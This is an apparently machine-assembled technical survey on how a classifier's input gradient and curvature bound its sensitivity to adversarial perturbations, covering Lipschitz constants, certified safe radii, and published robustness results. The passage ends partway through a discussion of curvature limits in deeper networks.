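# When a classifier's local gradient bounds its sensitivity, and what to do when the model is not smooth

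## Input gradients, distances and worst-case change

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or emails, into a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers now in use are neural networks, which are chains of simple numerical functions whose weights are learned from labelled examples. Many are accurate but fragile, and a change to a photograph too small for a person to notice can change the label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of this weakness to two groups working independently. One evaded support vector machines and neural networks by deliberately altering their inputs. The other found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example" for the altered input.

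The fastest way to measure such fragility is to differentiate the classifier's output with respect to its input, which takes one backward pass through the network. The derivative describes the classifier only at that input, so the problem is how much we can infer from it about the classifier's behavior at every nearby input.

### Scores, margins and distances

A classifier with K classes computes K scores for an input x, f₁(x) to f_K(x), and outputs the class with the highest score. Call that class c. For any other class j, the margin function g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) is positive where c scores higher than j and zero on the boundary between them. A change δ to the input therefore leaves the label the same as long as g(x + δ) is positive for every j. The margin matters more than the individual scores because two scores can both rise steeply in the same direction while the difference between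 them stays constant.

Any statement about a classifier's sensitivity has to specify the norm used to measure the size of a change to the input. Three common norms are ℓ∞, the size of the change's largest coordinate; ℓ₂, its Euclidean length; and ℓ₁, the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates. The neighbourhood of radius ε around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x in the chosen norm. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued for ℓ∞ because an image with 8 bits per pixel discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to react when every pixel changes by less than that. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) thought this choice reasonable but arbitrary, since ℓ∞ gives the same size to a change in one corner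 pixel and to the same change across the whole picture.

The input gradient ∇g(x) is the vector of derivatives of g with respect to each coordinate of the input, whereas the gradient used in training is taken with respect to the weights. For a step δ, the first-order change in g is ∇g(x)·δ, the sum of each derivative times the movement in its coordinate. The largest first-order change for a step of length ε is ε times the dual norm of the gradient, where the dual is taken of the norm that measures the step. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ₁, the dual of ℓ₁ is ℓ∞, and ℓ₂ is its own dual.

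### The linear case, where one gradient is enough

For example, the margin function g(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ equals 2 at the point x = (2, 1). Its gradient is w = (3, −4) everywhere, so the change predicted from the gradient is exact. Flipping the label requires lowering g by 2, and the dual norm of w is the most that g can fall per unit of distance.

| Norm limiting the change | Dual norm of w | Distance to the boundary | Change that gets there |
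|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, largest coordinate | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 | x₁ down 0.29, x₂ up 0.29 |
| ℓ₂, Euclidean length | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 2/5 = 0.40 | x₁ down 0.24, x₂ up 0.32 |
| ℓ₁, sum of absolute values | 4 | 2/4 = 0.50 | x₂ up 0.50, x₁ unchanged |

These distances are exact. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the general formula for a linear classifier with offset b, in which the distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b| divided by the dual norm of w. Computing it requires only the gradient, w, and the margin, |w·x + b|.

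Small changes to each input can add up to a large change in the score when there are ten thousand inputs rather than two. Suppose every weight is 0.1 or −0.1 and each input may move by 0.01. If the inputs move up or down at random, their effects mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.1. If each input moves in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, the score shifts by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples this way. With n inputs, an average weight of size m and a maximum change of ε per input, the worst shift is εmn, which grows with n even when ε is fixed. They tested this explanation on logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% after each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, had moved by 0.25 in the worst direction.

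The growth is slower than this count suggests. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that a typical weight shrinks as inputs are added, because standard initialization gives each weight a variance of 1/n. A typical weight is then about 1/√n in size, so the sizes of n weights add up to about √n. They proved this rate for a wide class of untrained networks and found in experiments that the growth persisted after training, though stronger penalties on the gradient weakened it.

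Tanay and Griffin raised a more basic objection, that the score can grow too. They enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 pixels to 200 × 200, which gave more than fifty times as many inputs, and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. The Euclidean change needed to misclassify 99% of the digits rose from 4.6 to 31, which is roughly the same change per pixel, so the higher dimension had not made the classifier more vulnerable.

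The two results are compatible. Random weights are unrelated to the picture, so the score keeps about the same size while the worst shift grows. Weights trained to tell a 3 from a 7 line up with the picture, so the score and the worst shift grow together. Robustness depends on the margin relative to the dual norm. Tanay and Griffin also built a case where that ratio is harmless, using images of 100 × 100 pixels with noise on the left half and solid black or white on the right. The trained weights were near zero on the left and near 1 on the right. A white image is then about 2,500 above the boundary and the weights sum to about 5,000, so the distance is 0.5 per pixel. Flipping the label therefore means turning the right half mid-grey, which a person would also call halfway between the classes.

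### Steepness over a region, and why labels have none

A function g is Lipschitz on a region if some number L satisfies |g(u) − g(v)| ≤ L‖u − v‖ for every pair of points u and v in it. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant, which is global if the region is the whole input space and local if it is a neighbourhood of one input. If g is differentiable and the region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), the Lipschitz constant equals the largest dual norm of the gradient in the region. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states this for Euclidean distance, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) states it for the other norms as well.

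The size of the gradient at a point, the local Lipschitz constant and the global Lipschitz constant are equal for a linear function but can differ for a nonlinear one. Consider g(x) = σ(x) − ½ at x = 5, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function. The slope there is about 0.0066. The steepest slope within distance 1 is about 0.018, at x = 4, and the steepest slope anywhere is 0.25, at x = 0, where the label also changes.

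All of this applies to a classifier's scores rather than its labels, so "a Lipschitz classifier" is shorthand for one with Lipschitz scores. The label is a hard threshold applied to the scores, so it stays constant on each side of a boundary and jumps at the boundary. If two classes are coded as 0 and 1, two inputs a millionth apart on opposite sides of the boundary have labels that differ by 1. L would have to be at least a million, and a closer pair would require a larger L. Brau and colleagues note that every Lipschitz function is continuous, so no classifier that ever changes its answer can be Lipschitz in its labels. The label's gradient can't measure this sensitivity either, because it is zero everywhere except on the boundary, where it does not exist.

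The scale of the scores is arbitrary, however. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes no labels but makes every gradient ten times larger, so a small gradient by itself is not evidence of robustness. The margin also grows tenfold, so the ratio of margin to gradient stays the same.

### Attacks, certificates and estimates

The distance r from x to the nearest input with a different label is usually infeasible to compute for a deep network. Researchers have proposed three substitutes, which are easy to confuse with one another.

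An attack searches for a nearby input that flips the label. If it finds one at distance 0.3, then 0.3 is an upper bound on r, the distance to the nearest such input. A failed attack does not prove a lower bound. A certificate is a proven lower bound on r, a radius within which no input has a different label. An estimate is meant to approximate such a bound without proving it. Weng and colleagues' CLEVER score, computed from gradients at sampled points, is an estimate and can be above or below r.

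The most common attack is the projected gradient attack. It repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss (the error measure used in training) and moves the input back into the neighbourhood whenever a step leaves it. AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein (2020) in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new model. Two of the four are projected gradient attacks that choose their own step sizes. Adversarial training, as *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes it, replaces each training input with the worst altered version an attack can find, then trains the network on those versions as usual.

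A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers that had proposed robust models. All but two classifiers had lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. One of their examples shows how an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. A network's scores were so large that rounding set almost every coordinate of its loss gradient to zero, which left the projected gradient attack without a useful direction. Dividing the scores by a constant, which changes no predicted label, gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, so passing it does not certify that a model is robust.

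Adversarial training has the same limit. Its search for the worst input is approximate, so training reduces a loss that may be lower than the true worst case, and, as Brau and colleagues note, the method gives no guarantee. They also distinguish between being robust and being provably robust. A network may be hard to fool even when no proof of this is available, while a linear classifier always has an exact radius, though it may be tiny. A certificate guarantees only that the label at x does not change within the neighbourhood, even if that label is wrong.

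### A safe radius from the steepest nearby gradient

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, turned gradients into a certificate for individual inputs. They assume that each score has a gradient that varies without jumps. The argument is short:

1. Walk in a straight line from x to x + δ. The total change in g is the sum of the slopes met on the way: g(x + δ) − g(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇g(x + tδ)·δ dt.
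2. At each point of the walk, ∇g·δ is at most the dual norm of the gradient there times the length of δ.
3. Let M(R) be the largest dual norm of ∇g anywhere within distance R of x. If δ is no longer than R, then g falls by at most M(R) times the length of δ.
4. For g to reach zero, δ must therefore have length at least g(x)/M(R).

The safe radius is the smaller of R and g(x)/M(R). It is capped at R because M(R) only bounds gradients within that distance of x. With several rival classes, the safe radius is the smallest of the radii computed for each. R can be chosen to make the safe radius as large as possible, but while a larger R raises the cap, it may also increase M(R). Weng and colleagues draw the same result as a double cone with its tip at the current margin and sides of slope ±L. The graph of g must stay inside the cone, so it cannot reach zero before the cone does.

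In the sigmoid example, the margin at x = 5 is 0.493 and the true distance to the boundary is 5. Dividing the margin by the global constant of 0.25 gives a certified radius of about 2.0, and dividing it by the steepest slope in the neighbourhood, with the best choice of R, gives about 3.4. Dividing it by the slope at x = 5 gives 74, which is not a valid certified radius because it is almost fifteen times the true distance.

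The local constant also improves on the global one in trained networks. Hein and Andriushchenko found that, for networks with a single hidden layer and two standard sets of small images, the local constant gave certificates about 1.4 to 8 times larger on average, depending on the images and the training method. They expected this because a good robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions and steep only between classes, and the steep parts alone determine the global constant.

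The certificate is hard to use because M(R) is a maximum over infinitely many points, which is difficult to compute or bound for a deep network. The gradient at x takes very little compute by comparison, and there is some evidence that it provides most of the information. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that average gradient size tracked vulnerability closely across the networks they trained, and concluded that the first-order prediction usually dominates. But an average over many inputs is not a bound at any one of them, and real networks are not linear over the distances that matter. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined piecewise-linear networks along the line from an image to its adversarial version. The line crossed many linear pieces, and more of them in the adversarial direction than in a random one.

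The steepest gradient in the neighbourhood of x gives a proven bound on how much the output can change, but finding it takes a lot of computation. The gradient at x is easy to compute, but on its own it proves a bound only if the function is linear. Whether it can replace the steepest gradient depends on how fast the gradient can change between x and the edge of the neighbourhood.

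## Why one gradient needs a limit on how fast it changes

A gradient measured at x becomes a bound over a neighbourhood once we know how far the gradient itself can drift inside that neighbourhood. The curvature constant β puts a number on this drift. It is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, the smallest number for which

‖∇g(u) − ∇g(v)‖* ≤ β‖u − v‖

for every pair of points u and v in the region, where the star marks the dual norm. A function is smooth if its β is finite. A linear function has β = 0. For a function with second derivatives, β is the largest size that the Hessian, the matrix of those derivatives, reaches in the region.

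Being Lipschitz does not limit how fast a function's gradient changes. ReLU, the function max(0, z) that many networks apply to their intermediate values, is Lipschitz with L = 1 because its slope is never more than 1. But its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, so two points on opposite sides of 0, a distance t apart, have gradients that differ by 1. β would have to be at least 1/t, and t can be as small as we like, so no finite β is large enough.

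It is easy to confuse a Lipschitz function with a function whose gradient is Lipschitz. *Adversarial LassoNet* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for selecting informative input variables, assumes a Lipschitz gradient and justifies the assumption by noting that ReLU, GELU and the sigmoid are Lipschitz functions. All three are, but ReLU's gradient is not Lipschitz. The paper's error bound therefore holds for a network of sigmoids but is unsupported for a network of ReLUs.

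### The bound and its proof

Take a step δ from x, with the whole line from x to x + δ inside the region where β holds.

1. The total change in g is again the sum of the slopes met on the way: g(x + δ) − g(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇g(x + tδ)·δ dt.
2. Subtract ∇g(x)·δ, the change predicted from the gradient at x. This leaves the remainder, ∫₀¹ (∇g(x + tδ) − ∇g(x))·δ dt.
3. A fraction t of the way along, the distance from x is t‖δ‖. The gradient there differs from the gradient at x by at most βt‖δ‖ in the dual norm, so the integrand is at most βt‖δ‖².
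4. The integral of t from 0 to 1 is ½, so the remainder is at most β‖δ‖²/2, whether it adds to the predicted change or reduces it.

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, give this proof for every ℓp norm.

Let b be the dual norm of ∇g(x). The largest predicted fall for steps of length up to ε is bε, so the largest true fall, D(ε), satisfies

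bε − βε²/2 ≤ D(ε) ≤ bε + βε²/2.

The same inequalities hold for the largest rise, and for any other smooth function of the input, such as a smooth loss.

The upper limit, bε + βε²/2, holds for every step in the neighbourhood, so it bounds the classifier's sensitivity. No tighter bound follows from b and β alone, because a parabola with slope −b at x whose slope decreases at the constant rate β falls by exactly this amount over a step of length ε.

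The lower bound requires only one step, of length ε, in the direction where the predicted fall is the full bε. Under ℓ∞, this means moving every coordinate by ε against the sign of its derivative. Curvature can cancel at most βε²/2 of that fall, so if b is greater than βε/2, a harmful direction certainly exists and the gradient gives it. If β is known and not too large, the gradient at a single point can therefore prove fragility when it is large and stability when it is small.

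Every comparison in Step 3 is between the gradient at x and the gradient at another point. Entesari and colleagues therefore replace β with a smaller "anchored" constant, in which one of the two points is fixed at x. The same proof still works.

### The safe radius, and a radius that guarantees a flip

Let γ be the margin g(x). The label cannot change in favour of this rival as long as bε + βε²/2 is less than γ. Solving the quadratic for ε gives the safe radius

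r = (−b + √(b² + 2βγ))/β.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues derived this formula for twice-differentiable classifiers in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). As with the earlier safe radius, r is capped at R if β holds only within distance R of x, and the final radius is the smallest r over all rivals. Multiplying top and bottom by b + √(b² + 2βγ) gives 2γ/(b + √(b² + 2βγ)), which is easier to read. As β shrinks to zero, this becomes γ/b, the exact distance for a linear function. If b is zero, it becomes √(2γ/β). The radius is therefore finite even where the gradient is zero, whereas dividing the margin by the gradient would give an infinite radius there.

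The published theorem defines b with the norm that measures the step, but the proof uses the dual norm, and only the dual norm gives a valid bound. The two norms are the same for ℓ₂, the only case in the paper's experiments on this formula, but they differ for ℓ∞. In the earlier linear example, with weights (3, −4) and margin 2, the gradient's ℓ∞ norm is 4, which would put the boundary at a distance of 0.5. The dual norm, ℓ₁, is 7, which gives the true distance of about 0.29.

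The lower side of the inequality gives a second radius. If bε − βε²/2 reaches γ, the margin has certainly run out. Entesari and colleagues solve for the smallest such ε,

(b − √(b² − 2βγ))/β,

and call it an attack certificate, since it proves that a label change exists at about that distance. It requires 2βγ to be no more than b². Otherwise the slope could flatten out before g reached zero.

Suppose the margin is 0.1 and the gradient norm is 1. By the two formulas, the nearest label change is between 0.095 and 0.106 away when β = 1, and between 0.085 and 0.138 away when β = 4. Above β = 5 there is no attack certificate, but the safe radius is still 0.083 at β = 5 and declines slowly as β increases further.

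### When the steepest slope gives the better bound

The previous section derived a different safe radius, γ/L, where L is the steepest slope in the region. Both bounds are valid, so the question is which is tighter. The steepest slope limits the change to Lε, and bε + βε²/2 is no larger than this when

ε ≤ 2(L − b)/β.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) state this crossover in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*. The local gradient helps most when the function is flat near x (b well below L) and its slope takes some distance to build up (β moderate). Beyond the crossover, the quadratic term makes the local bound looser than the bound from L alone. Entesari and Fazlyab compute both bounds, along with a third that uses the Hessian at x, and keep the smallest, which takes almost no extra computation.

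In the sigmoid example from the previous section, g(x) = σ(x) − ½ at x = 5, the slope at x is 0.0066, L is 0.25 and β is 1/(6√3), or about 0.096. The crossover is at about 5.1 and the boundary is at a distance of 5, so the gradient gives the tighter bound all the way to the boundary. The resulting safe radius is 3.1, compared with 2.0 from the global steepest slope and 3.4 from the steepest slope in a well-chosen neighbourhood. There is no attack certificate, because b² is about 0.00004, far below 2βγ, which is about 0.09.

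Weng and colleagues compared the two radii on a seven-layer network for small colour photographs. The network used tanh, a smooth function, in place of ReLU. They estimated both L and β by sampling, so the resulting radii were estimates and not certificates. For each image they considered three rival classes:

| Rival class | Average change an attack needed | Images where the curvature-based radius was larger |
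|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.10 | 82% |
| Random | 0.26 | 24% |
| Least likely | 0.31 | 46% |

The runner-up's boundary is the closest, and the local gradient should do better at distances below the crossover, so the first row fits the theory. Distance does not explain why the gradient did better against the least likely class than against a random one.

### A sigmoid that steepens into a step

Everything so far is useful only if β is small enough. The function f(x) = σ(k(x − 0.1)) shows what happens when β is too large. It rises from near 0 to near 1 around x = 0.1, more steeply for larger k. If we start at x = 0, allowing changes of up to ε = 0.2 is enough to cross the whole rise.

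| k | Change predicted from the gradient | True largest change | Bound from gradient and β | Bound from steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.27 | 0.91 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 19 | 5.0 |

At k = 10 the method works. The slope at x = 0 is 1.97, so the predicted change is 0.39. The curvature constant is k²/(6√3), about 9.6, so the remainder is at most 0.19. The true change must therefore be between 0.20 and 0.59, and it is 0.46. The steepest slope gives a slightly tighter upper bound because ε is past the crossover at 0.11.

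At k = 100, the slope at x = 0 drops to 0.0045 because the function is almost flat until shortly before x = 0.1. Extrapolating from the gradient gives a change of about 0.001, but the true change is nearly 1, the full range of the function. The bound of 19 is valid, and replacing the constant of 962 with the anchored constant of about 250 lowers it to 5. Both bounds are useless because f can never change by more than 1.

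As k grows without limit, the slope at x = 0 shrinks towards zero roughly as k·e^(−k/10), while L grows in proportion to k and β in proportion to k². In the limit, f is a hard threshold. Its gradient at x = 0 is exactly zero, the true change is 1, and no finite L or β exists.

As k grows, the safe radius becomes too small, which is less dangerous than the raw gradient's overestimate. If the label changes when f passes ½, the change happens at x = 0.1 for every k. The formula gives a safe radius of 0.095 at k = 10 and 0.032 at k = 100. Beyond that, the radius shrinks toward zero as 3.2/k, but the certificate remains valid. Dividing the margin by the local slope instead gives 0.12 at k = 10, which is already too large, and 110 at k = 100, and the result keeps growing without limit.

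Measuring the curvature at x as well as the slope does not fix this. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) replaces β in the radius formula with the largest curvature at x. It assumes that the loss is close to quadratic near x, and under that assumption derives lower and upper bounds on the distance to a label change. The bounds meet when the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. In a network that classifies small colour photographs, the average alignment between these two directions was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. Further training on adversarial examples raised it to 0.90.

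The bounds can be fairly tight if the quadratic assumption holds, but measurements at x alone can't show that it does. At k = 100, the curvature at x = 0 is only 0.45 and the formula gives a distance of about 1.5, but the boundary is at 0.1. A certificate needs a limit on the curvature everywhere in the neighbourhood. The next section explains how to compute one.

Removing the sigmoid easily solves the problem in this example. The score inside it, k(x − 0.1), is linear, so dividing its absolute value at x = 0 by its slope gives exactly 0.1, whatever k is. This is a good reason to apply the formula to margins between raw scores rather than to probabilities. Removing the steep function does not work when it is in the middle of the network, because later layers depend on its output.

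Trained networks can also behave like the steep sigmoid. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) multiplied the last-layer weights of a trained image network by a factor s, which doesn't change the predicted labels, and tracked the loss along the path of an attack. The loss rose steadily from the first step when s was 0.5, but when s was 50 it stayed almost constant before suddenly shooting up.

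In a separate test, a projected gradient attack reduced the original network's accuracy to 0%. With s = 100, the same network kept 93% accuracy under the attack, as high as on clean images. But the altered images that had fooled the original network also fooled every scaled version. The scaling had flattened the loss around the clean images, which disabled the attack without moving the decision boundary.

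### Remainders that need no second derivative

The constant β is a crude summary because a bound based on it treats the gradient as changing at the region's fastest rate along the whole step. For a function with kinks, β does not exist. Two groups have instead put the remainder itself into the bound.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, define ω(ε) as the largest amount by which the loss ℓ can exceed its first-order prediction, over every input x and every step v of length at most ε:

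ω(ε) = sup [ℓ(x + v) − ℓ(x) − ∇ℓ(x)·v].

Their loss is the highest rival score minus the correct class's score, so it equals minus the margin for a correctly classified input and reaches zero at the boundary. The label is therefore safe within ε if bε + ω(ε) ≤ γ, which is the earlier condition with ω(ε) in place of βε²/2. For a smooth function, ω(ε) is at most βε²/2, but for a hard threshold it is at least the height of the jump, however small ε is.

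Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, take the maximum at a single input:

γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|, over all δ of length at most ε.

This γ(ε, x) is a remainder (unrelated to the margin γ), so the loss at x + δ differs from the loss at x by at most |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x). Qin and colleagues introduced it to train networks to keep it small, which a later section covers.

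The steep sigmoid shows how much the choice matters. With ε = 0.2, these are the limits on the remainder when each definition is applied to f:

| k | γ(ε, x) at x = 0 | ω(ε), over all inputs | βε²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 19 |

At k = 10 the three values nearly agree. At k = 100 the remainder at x = 0 is about 1.0, and adding the predicted 0.001 gives almost exactly the true worst change. The value of ω(ε) is larger because its worst case is an input in the middle of the climb, where the tangent is steep and soon overshoots the function, and ω(ε) applies that same error to inputs on the flat part. But ω(ε) has to be found only once per network. After that, each new image needs one evaluation of the loss and one gradient, while γ(ε, x) requires a new maximization for every image.

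Computing γ(ε, x) is no easier than the original problem of finding the point near x where the loss is highest. It requires searching the same neighbourhood for the point where the loss minus a linear term is most extreme. If the gradient at x is zero, the linear term vanishes and the remainder is the whole change in the loss, so any general method for computing the remainder exactly would also compute the worst change at every such input. Qin and colleagues note that finding the exact worst perturbation is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Computing ω(ε) also requires a search over all inputs.

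In practice, Qin and colleagues approximate γ(ε, x) with 50 steps of a gradient-based search, while Finlay and Oberman sample the remainder over batches of images and extrapolate to an estimated maximum. Finlay and Oberman say that ω(ε) can be computed exactly only for the simplest networks, and they call the bounds based on their estimate a heuristic measure of robustness.

A search for the worst point tends to underestimate the remainder because it can miss that point, and a bound with too small a remainder may be false. An upper limit on β is cruder, but any error makes the remainder too large, so the bound still holds. It can also be computed from the network's weights without searching the neighbourhood.

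### Keeping the curvature and dropping the gradient

A bound needs both terms, and leaving out the gradient is as serious a mistake as leaving out β. Walter and colleagues left out the gradient in a certificate based on flatness, the idea that a network whose loss curves little around its trained weights should also resist changes to its inputs.

The derivation begins with the last layer, which multiplies a vector of features by a matrix of weights. A change in the features has the same effect on the scores as a suitable change in the weights, so a limit on how the loss responds to the weights also limits how it responds to the features. Walter and colleagues use this to expand the loss into a gradient term, a curvature term and a third-order remainder. They then assume that training has reached a minimum, where the gradient is zero, and drop the gradient term. They compute a safe radius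 from the curvature, the remainder and a few constants.

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, identified the error. Training minimizes the average loss over a dataset, so the average gradient is zero at the minimum, but the gradients of individual examples only have to cancel out. With the usual cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class), a single example's gradient is never zero at finite weights unless its features are all zero, because making the correct class more probable always lowers the loss.

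Opazo's counterexample has two classes, one input variable and three training examples, all at x = 1. Two examples have label 1 and one has label 0. The best the classifier can do is give label 1 a probability of 2/3. At that point, the example with label 0 pulls the weights twice as hard as each example with label 1, in the opposite direction, so the average gradient is zero.

Moving one of the examples with label 1 from x = 1 to x = 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232. The published expression allows a rise of at most 0.000011, so the true rise is more than 210 times that limit. Used as a certificate, the expression guarantees that any change in x of up to 0.030 will raise the loss by no more than 0.0001, but this change of 0.010 raises it by about 23 times that amount. The label does not flip in this example, but the certificate still fails because it only guarantees a limit on the loss.

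The same failure occurs wherever the gradient is nonzero. In at least one direction, the loss rises in proportion to the step size, and for a small enough step this rise exceeds any combination of the step size's square and cube. So no expression that uses only curvature can bound the rise in loss near such a point, and the violation grows relative to the bound as the step shrinks.

Opazo then checked whether the missing term matters in trained networks, using five networks for small colour photographs and 2,048 test images. For each pair of network and image, he moved the last layer's input features in the direction of the gradient. In all 10,240 pairs, the loss rose by more than the curvature term at every step size up to 0.3% of the features' length. At a step of 0.1%, the gradient term was typically about ten times the curvature term. When the radius was computed from curvature alone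 for a permitted rise of 0.10, the loss rose by more than 0.10 in 24% of pairs.

Opazo's repair restores the gradient term, which gives this section's safe radius applied to the loss as a function of the features. The permitted rise replaces the margin, and β is D²/4, where D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. In the three-example case, this bound allows a rise of 0.0023165, and the true rise is 0.0023158. The bound held in every test on the trained networks, but it loosened with distance. The typical ratio of bound to true rise was 1.04 at the smallest step and 38 at a step of 1% of the features' length, where the quadratic term dominated. The repaired bound covers only changes to the features. To get a radius around the input, one must divide the feature radius by a proven Lipschitz constant for all the layers that compute those features.

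## Computing curvature limits for smooth networks

A proven limit on β can be computed from the network's weights and its activation function σ, which the network applies to each intermediate value. The second derivative of σ must be bounded. It lies between 0 and 0.25 for softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of ReLU. The bounds are ±0.096 for the sigmoid and ±0.77 for tanh.

Singla and Feizi (2020) were the first to use such limits to prove a curvature limit for a deep network, in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*.

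### The Hessian as a sum over layers

Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds constants and applies σ to every entry of the result, except that the last layer has no σ. Let z_I be the vector that enters σ in layer I. By the chain rule, the Hessian of the margin function in a network of L layers is

∇²g(x) = Σ B_Iᵀ diag(F_I ⊙ σ″(z_I)) B_I, summed over I = 1, …, L − 1.

Here B_I holds the derivatives of z_I with respect to the input, F_I holds the derivatives of g with respect to the outputs of layer I, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The weight matrices are linear, so all the curvature comes from the neurons. Each neuron contributes its σ″, multiplied by its effect on the margin and by the square of the input's effect on the neuron.

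With two layers, B₁ is the first weight matrix and F₁ is the difference v between the two classes' output weights. The Hessian is the sum of vᵢ σ″(zᵢ) wᵢwᵢᵀ over all neurons, where wᵢ is the weight vector of neuron i. Only σ″(zᵢ) depends on the input. Singla and Feizi replace each σ″(zᵢ) with its upper or lower limit, whichever makes the term larger. This gives a fixed matrix whose largest eigenvalue, M, is at least as large as any eigenvalue of the Hessian at any input. The opposite choice gives a lower limit, m, on those eigenvalues.

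Suppose a network has one input and two softplus neurons, both with input weight 1, and its margin is the first neuron's output minus the second's. The method gives M = 0.25 and m = −0.25. These limits are almost exact if the neurons bend at widely separated inputs. If they bend at the same input, their outputs cancel and g is constant, with zero curvature, but the method still gives ±0.25 because it chooses each neuron's σ″ separately.

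In deeper networks, B_I and F_I also depend on the input, through the slopes of the neurons. Singla and Feizi bound B_I by multiplying the norms of the weight matrices up to layer I by the steepest slope of σ at each activation in between. They bound F_I in a similar way, using the absolute values of the later weights. This gives a single limit on both positive and negative curvature. Absolute values discard the signs of the weights, so in the two-neuron example this version gives 0.5 instead of 0.25.

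### A certificate that is sometimes exact

The previous section's formula for the safe radius replaces g with the worst parabola that b and β allow. Singla and Feizi's certificate uses g itself. Finding the nearest label change means minimizing ½‖x′ − x‖² over all points x′ where g(x′) = 0, which is hard because the boundary can have almost any shape. They remove the constraint and add a multiple of g to the quantity being minimized:

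d(η) = min over all x′ of ½‖x′ − x‖² + η g(x′).

The added term is zero on the boundary, so d(η) is at most half the squared distance to the boundary for any η. This makes √(2d(η)) a safe radius whenever d(η) is positive.

The remaining problem is to minimize the new objective. Its Hessian is I + η∇²g, whose eigenvalues lie between 1 + ηm and 1 + ηM. If η is between −1/M and −1/m, no eigenvalue is negative, so the objective is convex and gradient steps lead to its global minimum. Singla and Feizi search this range for the best η, trying up to 30 values with up to 20 gradient steps each.

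If the minimizing point for the best η lies on the boundary, it is the nearest point where the label changes to that rival, and the certificate is exact. This happened for 44%, 23% and 20% of test images in networks of two, three and four layers trained to have low curvature. Without that training, the shares were 2.2%, 0.12% and 0.01%.

In the sigmoid example, g(x) = σ(x) − ½ at x = 5, the largest allowed η is 10.4. The minimizing point is only 0.07 from x, where the margin is still 0.49, so the certificate is not exact. Even so, d proves a safe radius of 3.2, slightly better than the 3.1 from the formula. The paper defines the certificate as the distance from x to the minimizing point. This distance equals the radius from d when the minimizing point is on the boundary, but here it is only 0.07.

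### Results on handwritten digits

Singla and Feizi also trained networks with the curvature limit added to the loss as a penalty, using altered images found by a similar convex search. They tested the resulting softplus networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with changes of Euclidean size up to 1.58. Changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.056, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a change of about that size. They compared the results with those of interval-based training, which tracks the range of values each neuron can take.

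| Layers | Certified accuracy, curvature | Certified accuracy, best interval-based | Clean accuracy, curvature | Clean accuracy, same interval-based network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.79% | 44.96% | 98.68% | 89.49% |
| 3 | 57.78% | 44.74% | 97.43% | 87.77% |
| 4 | 53.19% | 44.66% | 95.60% | 90.17% |

These were strong results in 2020, but Singla and Feizi certified each image only against the runner-up class. Another class can have a closer boundary, so checking all nine other classes could lower the curvature figures but not raise them.

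The advantage also shrank with depth, and deeper networks needed a heavier penalty. With the penalty weight that gave the two-layer network a certified accuracy of 69.79%, the four-layer network reached only 6.25%. Raising the weight sevenfold increased this to 53.19% but lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

### Why the limits loosen with depth

For sigmoid networks trained on altered digits, Singla and Feizi compared the proven limit with the largest curvature they measured at test images. The figures are averages over pairs of classes:

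| Layers | Measured, no penalty | Proven limit, no penalty | Measured, with penalty | Proven limit, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 | 72 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 19 | 3,295 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
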